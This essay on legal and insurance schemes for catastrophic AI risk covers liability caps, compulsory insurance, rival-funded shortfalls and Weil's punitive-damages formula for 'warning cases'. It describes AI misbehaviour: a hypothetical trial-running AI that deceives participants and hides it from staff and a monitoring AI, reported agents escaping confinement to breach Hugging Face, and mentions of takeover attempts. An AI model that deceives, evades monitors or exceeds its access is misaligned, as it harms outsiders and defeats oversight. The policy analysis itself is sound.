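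Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before the new exclusions. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Anthropic warned investors in October that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for insurers to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

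### Insurance that rises with a model's capabilities

Weil wants legislatures to require more insurance as models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to convince an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover at an affordable price, or raise enough capital from investors to insure itself. If it could do neither, it could not deploy the system. The requirement would give a more cautious party a say in whether to deploy, and would make the developer pay for risk from the day of deployment.

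Under this plan, the insurer covers the loss up to the required amount, and victims bear whatever the insurer and developer cannot pay. Trout reports that Weil would prefer the insurance to pay only after the developer has used up its own assets, which limits moral hazard. Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer had to carry $20 billion of such cover, and the premium reflected its precautions. With $25 billion at stake instead of $5 billion, its cheapest choice would be the $50 million option, at a total cost of $175 million. Insurance would halve the risk, but the developer would still not choose the $200 million option.

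Finding an insurer would be difficult. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer coverage of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount. Trout expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million. The largest technology companies could still insure themselves, so a high insurance requirement might stop a careful startup but not a larger, less careful company.

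### A specialized insurer for catastrophes

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes to create the missing insurer. Only the few frontier developers would need cover, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions, and could not get it from its own insurance subsidiary. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would make commercial insurers cover the risk jointly, at a higher price.

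Members of a mutual share each other's losses through their premiums, so each has a reason to watch the others. But $2 billion would do little through the premium alone, because it would raise what Ramakrishnan's developer has at stake to only $7 billion, and the $10 million option would still be the cheapest. Trout's plan therefore relies on the insurer to inspect developers, pay for safety research and set conditions.

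Trout's best evidence that insurers will work to reduce the risks they cover is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs (Trout (2024), *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). However, nuclear inspectors know what a safe plant looks like, while an AI insurer would have to find out what makes a frontier model safe, and most of the experts work for the companies it would inspect.

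Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer could reduce its payouts by keeping industry standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the insurer saves money only if less harm occurs. This is a reason not to combine his plan with Ramakrishnan's rule.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for companies that sell AI could leave the people it protects worse off. If a chatbot's bad advice puts a user in the hospital, her health insurance may already cover the bill. Under strict liability, the developer would insure against the same bill and pass the premiums on in its prices, so she would pay twice for much the same protection. She would be worse off unless the extra safety is worth more than the extra insurance costs.

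This is a serious objection to strict liability for ordinary injuries to customers. It is weaker for catastrophes, because many victims never paid the developer's prices. Liability would also duplicate less existing insurance, though health and life insurers would cover part of the cost of a pandemic.

### Making rivals cover the shortfall

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. He bases this on the state funds through which insurance companies cover a failed insurer's obligations. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from things like computing power, model size and AI revenue.

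Rivals would then bear the loss, up to what they could pay together, and would have a strong reason to prevent it. While Ramakrishnan's developer spends only $10 million on safety, its rivals face a 1 percent chance of owing $195 billion, an expected cost of $1.95 billion. Spending $200 million instead would cut that to $195 million. The switch would cost the developer $145 million and save its rivals $1.755 billion, so they could pay the developer to switch and still be far better off. If ten rivals shared the liability equally, each would save enough to pay for the switch alone.

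But each would prefer that another paid, and they would have to check that the developer took the precautions. Friedman expects safety agreements, outside audits and shared safety tools, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow them. The formula itself would do less to encourage care, because it depends mainly on a developer's size. A careful company with a large model could owe more than a reckless one with a small model.

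To limit moral hazard, rivals could start paying only after the responsible developer had exhausted its own assets. This would leave that developer's own incentive to prevent harm unchanged. Friedman also considers having rivals pay sooner, because bankruptcy might stop a developer that was close to a safety breakthrough, or pass its technology to a less scrupulous buyer. But paying sooner could weaken the incentive. If rivals took over after the first $500 million, Ramakrishnan's developer would no longer find even the $10 million option worth buying. Friedman suggests making the developer repay its rivals over time, which would restore some of the incentive.

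### Capping liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits their liability for an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the limit as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Operators and their insurers pay up to the limit, and the public effectively bears the rest, either as taxpayers or as uncompensated victims.

Trout's 2024 paper recommends a similar scheme for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers alone would be liable, and their liability would be strict but capped. He argues that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a legal cap well above what a developer owns, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than there is now, and that without a cap premiums would be prohibitive. He doubts that a cap much above, for example, $200 billion would make developers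 more careful, though it would reduce activity.

Ramakrishnan's figures support his claim about care. With a cap of $40 billion, and enough insurance to pay it, the developer would choose the $200 million option, as it would if it were liable for the full $200 billion. But its expected damages would be $40 million instead of $200 million. The developer would therefore go ahead with a project worth $300 million, because the project would cost it only $240 million, even though the cost to society would be $400 million.

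Weil argues against capping AI developers' liability the way the Price-Anderson Act caps that of nuclear plant operators. He says regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so they can control the risk that operators do not pay for, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

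His objection is strongest when the best precautions leave a lot of risk. Without the $200 million option, the lowest achievable risk would be 0.5 percent. The expected harm would then be $1 billion, of which a developer with a $40 billion cap would bear $200 million. The project worth $300 million would still go ahead, at a total cost to society of $1.05 billion. But abolishing the cap would change nothing unless someone could pay the other $160 billion, which is why Weil wants courts to charge developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens.

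## Punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen

Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened, so courts need another way to charge developers for the risk of one. Weil would use warning cases, in which an AI system causes harm that the developer or its insurer can pay for, but in a way that shows the system could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would pay the victims ordinary compensation plus punitive damages equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, by contrast, applies only after a catastrophe, when most of the damages may be impossible to collect.

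Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from a less capable AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, who sue. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, or $2 billion in expected harm. Divided among the 100 participants, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

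A system willing to deceive people to reach its goal in a drug trial might have caused a catastrophe beyond the trial if it had had a more ambitious goal or waited for a better opportunity. Its developer presumably thought it was honest, and so could hardly have been sure that it would fail in such a limited way. If the developer could show good reason to believe that the system's goals were narrow, the risk and the award would both be smaller.

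Weil first made the proposal in 2024, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Ramakrishnan lists a later version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, with punitive damages still in the subtitle. The formula below comes from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a forum post by Weil that accompanied the 2024 draft.

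### The formula

The punitive damages for one plaintiff, S, are:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct ($2 billion in the example).
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages ($100,000).
- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the conduct ($10 million, if the injuries were certain to happen).
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
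- EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

The elasticities direct the punitive damages toward injuries whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. Suppose the system also makes ordinary arithmetic mistakes with doses, which do $100,000 of harm to each of another 100 people. Better arithmetic would prevent those injuries but would not make a catastrophe less likely, so EP is 0 for these victims and they receive no punitive damages. EP is 1 for the deceived participants. CT is now $20 million and EA is 0.5, so each of them still receives $20 million in punitive damages. A developer that fixes only the arithmetic saves $10 million in compensation but still owes $2 billion in punitive damages.

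Without the elasticities, each of the 200 victims would receive $10 million. If the developer then fixed the arithmetic but the jury did not lower CT to match, the developer's punitive damages would fall to $1 billion, even though the risk of catastrophe had not changed.

The elasticities enter the formula only as a ratio, so they do not reduce total punitive damages when every compensable harm is weakly related to catastrophe. Suppose deception is the only problem, and a precaution halves the number of victims but cuts the catastrophic risk by 10 percent. EP and EA are then both 0.2, and their ratio is 1. N falls to $1.8 billion and CT to $5 million, so each of the 50 remaining victims receives $36 million. The developer saves $200 million in punitive damages, which equals the reduction in expected uninsurable harm.

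### When a warning case is unlikely

If the warning case had only a 25 percent chance of happening, rather than being certain as assumed so far, the award would have to be $8 billion for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion. Weil does not do this calculation himself, but his formula gives the same result if CT is the harm expected beforehand. CT is then 25 percent of $10 million, or $2.5 million, and each victim receives $80 million.

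One passage of Weil's forum post suggests a different reading of CT. Weil assumes there that the developer will withdraw the system once its misalignment is discovered, so estimating CT only requires estimating the harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $10 million however unlikely the injuries had been, and the award would stay at $2 billion. A developer with a 25 percent chance of facing that award would expect to pay only $500 million. Elsewhere in the post, Weil defines CT as expected harm, which fits the scheme's purpose much better.

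But that definition produces enormous awards when warning cases are rare. The table compares the two readings and shows what a developer with $5 billion in assets would expect to pay.

| Chance of a warning case | Award if CT is expected harm | Expected payment if the developer can pay it all | Expected payment if it has $5bn | Expected payment if CT is actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |
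| 25% | $8bn | $2bn | $1.25bn | $500m |
| 1% | $200bn | $2bn | $50m | $20m |

At a 1 percent chance, the award is as uncollectable as the damages for a real catastrophe. The developer with $5 billion bears the full expected harm only if the chance of a warning case is at least 40 percent ($2 billion divided by $5 billion). Another $20 billion of insurance that covered such awards would lower that threshold to 8 percent. Nathan Labenz, introducing a later interview with Weil on his podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Liability for AI Harms*), calls the proposal promising partly because a judgment could threaten the existence of even the richest companies. But once an award exceeds everything a company has, making it larger no longer changes the company's decisions.

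Awards that large could also make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a company expecting a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection", taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the developer with $5 billion has an 80 percent chance of losing everything in a pending case, its expected wealth is only $1 billion, so another disaster would reduce that wealth by at most $1 billion.

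In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil accepts that the scheme depends on each dangerous system having a high probability of producing a warning case before it causes a catastrophe. There need not be many such cases, and in principle there could be none, because a developer that expects punitive damages may work hard enough on safety to prevent them.

The host, Daniel Filan, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that such a system might try to take over and fail, or might care only about a short-term goal and not mind getting caught. Even if one system gave no warning, he suggested, a slightly different version might have, and developers would have to guard against this. He did not claim to know how common warning cases would be. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable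 Risks from AI*, doubts that harms correlated with uninsurable risks will be easy to find.

### Preventing the warning but not the catastrophe

A developer could also deliberately make a warning case less likely. It might train a model out of the small deceptions people notice, without changing whatever would lead the model to do something worse. Weil told AXRP that this worried him.

His formula gives some protection, because if CT is the harm expected beforehand, making a warning case half as likely doubles the award and leaves the expected payment unchanged. As his post acknowledges, this protection fails if the developer eliminates warning cases entirely. The table shows that it fails much sooner for a developer with limited assets. Cutting the chance of a warning case from 100 percent to 1 percent would reduce expected punitive damages for the developer with $5 billion from $2 billion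 to $50 million. Halving the risk of catastrophe would save it only $1 billion. If the two measures cost the same, the developer would choose to make warning cases rarer, which does not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Estimating the risk in court

N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it and the probability that it would do it if capable, then multiply the two. A 10 percent chance of being capable and a 2 percent chance of doing it if capable give a 0.2 percent risk. Multiplying each risk by the harm and adding up the results gives a minimum for N, since evaluators will have missed some possibilities.

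Small probabilities matter a great deal here. Weil gave AXRP the example of a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people, and one in a million of wiping out humanity. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the first risk adds $1 billion to N and the second adds $80 billion. An expert who put the risk of extinction at one in 100 million would add only $800 million for it, and it is hard to see what evidence would tell a jury which expert was right. (Read literally, existing law might value a quick and painless extinction at zero, because almost no state lets survivors sue for what life was worth to the person who died. Weil doubts that courts would go that far, but would change the statutes.)

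Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen the system fail. This advantage is limited because N, as his forum post explains, is the risk a reasonable person would have estimated at deployment. The jury can use the failure to help identify which dangers to examine and what the developer should have known, but it must not raise its estimate simply because something went wrong.

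He also argues that juries need not be accurate as long as they don't err systematically in one direction. That is true only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, but juries award $20 billion in one case out of ten and nothing in the others. The average award is correct, but a developer that has only $5 billion expects to pay $500 million. Trout similarly objects that the signal would be so noisy that developers might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures.

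Legislators could make awards more predictable by fixing a formula in advance. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one that would increase punitive damages with the number of listed warning signs that a case matched. Weil objects that the weights are arbitrary and that many of the signs are matters of degree, though he would welcome a formula with numbers that juries could estimate more easily.

Basing damages on N also gives developers another reason not to test, because an evaluation that finds a serious risk could cost them billions in court. Counting what a developer should have known reduces this problem but does not remove it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer that loses a lawsuit had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent experts to investigate such risks. A court could award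 these damages without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough without regulation.

### Legal limits on punitive damages

US courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove against an AI developer. Weil objects to this requirement because he thinks the main reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone sometimes deters too little, which can be true when a developer was merely negligent, or even careful. He cites A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued that damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. If only one victim in four sues, for example, each one who does should receive four times the harm they suffered. The $8 billion award is based on the same reasoning.

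Courts did not adopt their argument, and Weil does not expect them to adopt his. Many people think punitive damages should express disapproval, and disapproval seems out of place when the defendant did nothing wrong. The law sometimes punishes people for harm that never happened. Attempted murder, for example, carries a longer sentence than assault, but the attacker intended to kill. Weil puts more hope in state legislatures, which could remove the requirement by statute.

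The US Constitution is a further obstacle, because courts have held that its guarantee of due process limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. The ratio in the clinical trial is 200 to 1, and it would be 800 to 1 if the chance of a warning case were 25 percent. Weil says courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples, though some precedents support them. He also thinks a statute might help by giving developers fair notice of what they could owe.

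On Weil's theory, the award should be compared with the harm the developer risked, and $2 billion is no more than the expected harm. This is a good economic answer, but a court would have to accept that people who suffered a total of $10 million of harm should receive $2 billion for a disaster that did not happen. Weil has suggested that some of the money could go elsewhere, which would not weaken deterrence because the developer would pay the same amount.

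### The July 2026 intrusions

The intrusions at Hugging Face resemble the clinical trial. OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement and harmed an outsider, but the damage was limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

According to OpenAI, the models were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. That suggests a narrow goal, but the clinical-trial system also seemed to have one, since it was trying to finish its study. Weil would ask whether OpenAI had good reason beforehand to be confident that agents able to break out and hack other companies would do nothing worse. This looks like a warning case, but that does not settle the size of the award. N would be $1 billion if the test carried a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe,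 and $1 million if the chance were one in a million.

Courts might not award any damages under existing law. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly breaks into a company's database. The break-ins cause no tangible damage or loss of data, but the company has to spend heavily to protect itself. He concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy for this. Hugging Face could have the same difficulty recovering damages, although its rebuilding costs might count as more than self-protection.

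Hugging Face may not want to sue in any case. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising OpenAI's help with the investigation. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the plaintiff that did sue, in September, was a public interest law group. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and that OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Under Weil's formula, a plaintiff with no compensable injury would receive no punitive damages, because CP would be zero.

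The suit alleges recklessness, or something close to it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. If an injured company proved that, it might win punitive damages even under current law, but the court would have no precedent for basing them on a catastrophe that did not happen.

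### Charging for the risk in advance

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. Every developer would pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability of each disaster in a regular survey. In the clinical-trial example, the fee would be $2 billion whether or not a warning case was likely.

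Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee and make sure that most respondents were independent. He would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that asks them to predict what others will say and rewards answers that turn out more common than predicted. In theory, answering honestly is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest.

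The fees would help fund safety research. Developers would choose which projects to contribute to, and the government would add more to projects with more contributors. In the usual version of this scheme, known as quadratic financing, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project receives $4 million if a single developer gives $4 million, but $16 million if four developers give $1 million each, with the government paying the other $12 million. This encourages research that helps the whole industry, which developers otherwise have too little reason to fund.

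For the fees to make developers more careful, the survey would have to ask experts how safe each developer's methods are. Trout criticizes the fees that US nuclear operators paid because the fees depended on a plant's power output, which gave operators almost no reason to run it more safely. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault. Weil favors liability over taxes because he doubts that anyone can judge safety accurately before a system has failed. But even a rough fee would give developers some incentive to prevent catastrophes that come without warning, which punitive damages would not.

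### Harms that liability cannot reach

Even frequent warning cases would not let courts address every risk, such as the pressure that one developer's release puts on its rivals. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that the race among developers may distort decisions for reasons largely unrelated to who pays for accidents, for instance if the winner expects to take most of the market. Weil suggests that exemptions from antitrust law could let companies agree to slow down.

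A US court can order a foreign developer to pay damages, but it may be unable to collect if the company has few assets in the United States. Strict American rules might also drive development abroad. Weil would like treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but recognizes that such a treaty between the United States and China may not be feasible.

Governments can often claim immunity from lawsuits, and when they can't, taxpayers pay the damages. Weil expects officials to respond more to political pressure than to damages, so liability would do little to restrain a government that used AI dangerously or nationalized the leading developers. Private companies may also be unable to stop another state's hackers from stealing their models, however much they would owe for the consequences. Weil favors security rules and direct government help to address the risk of such theft.
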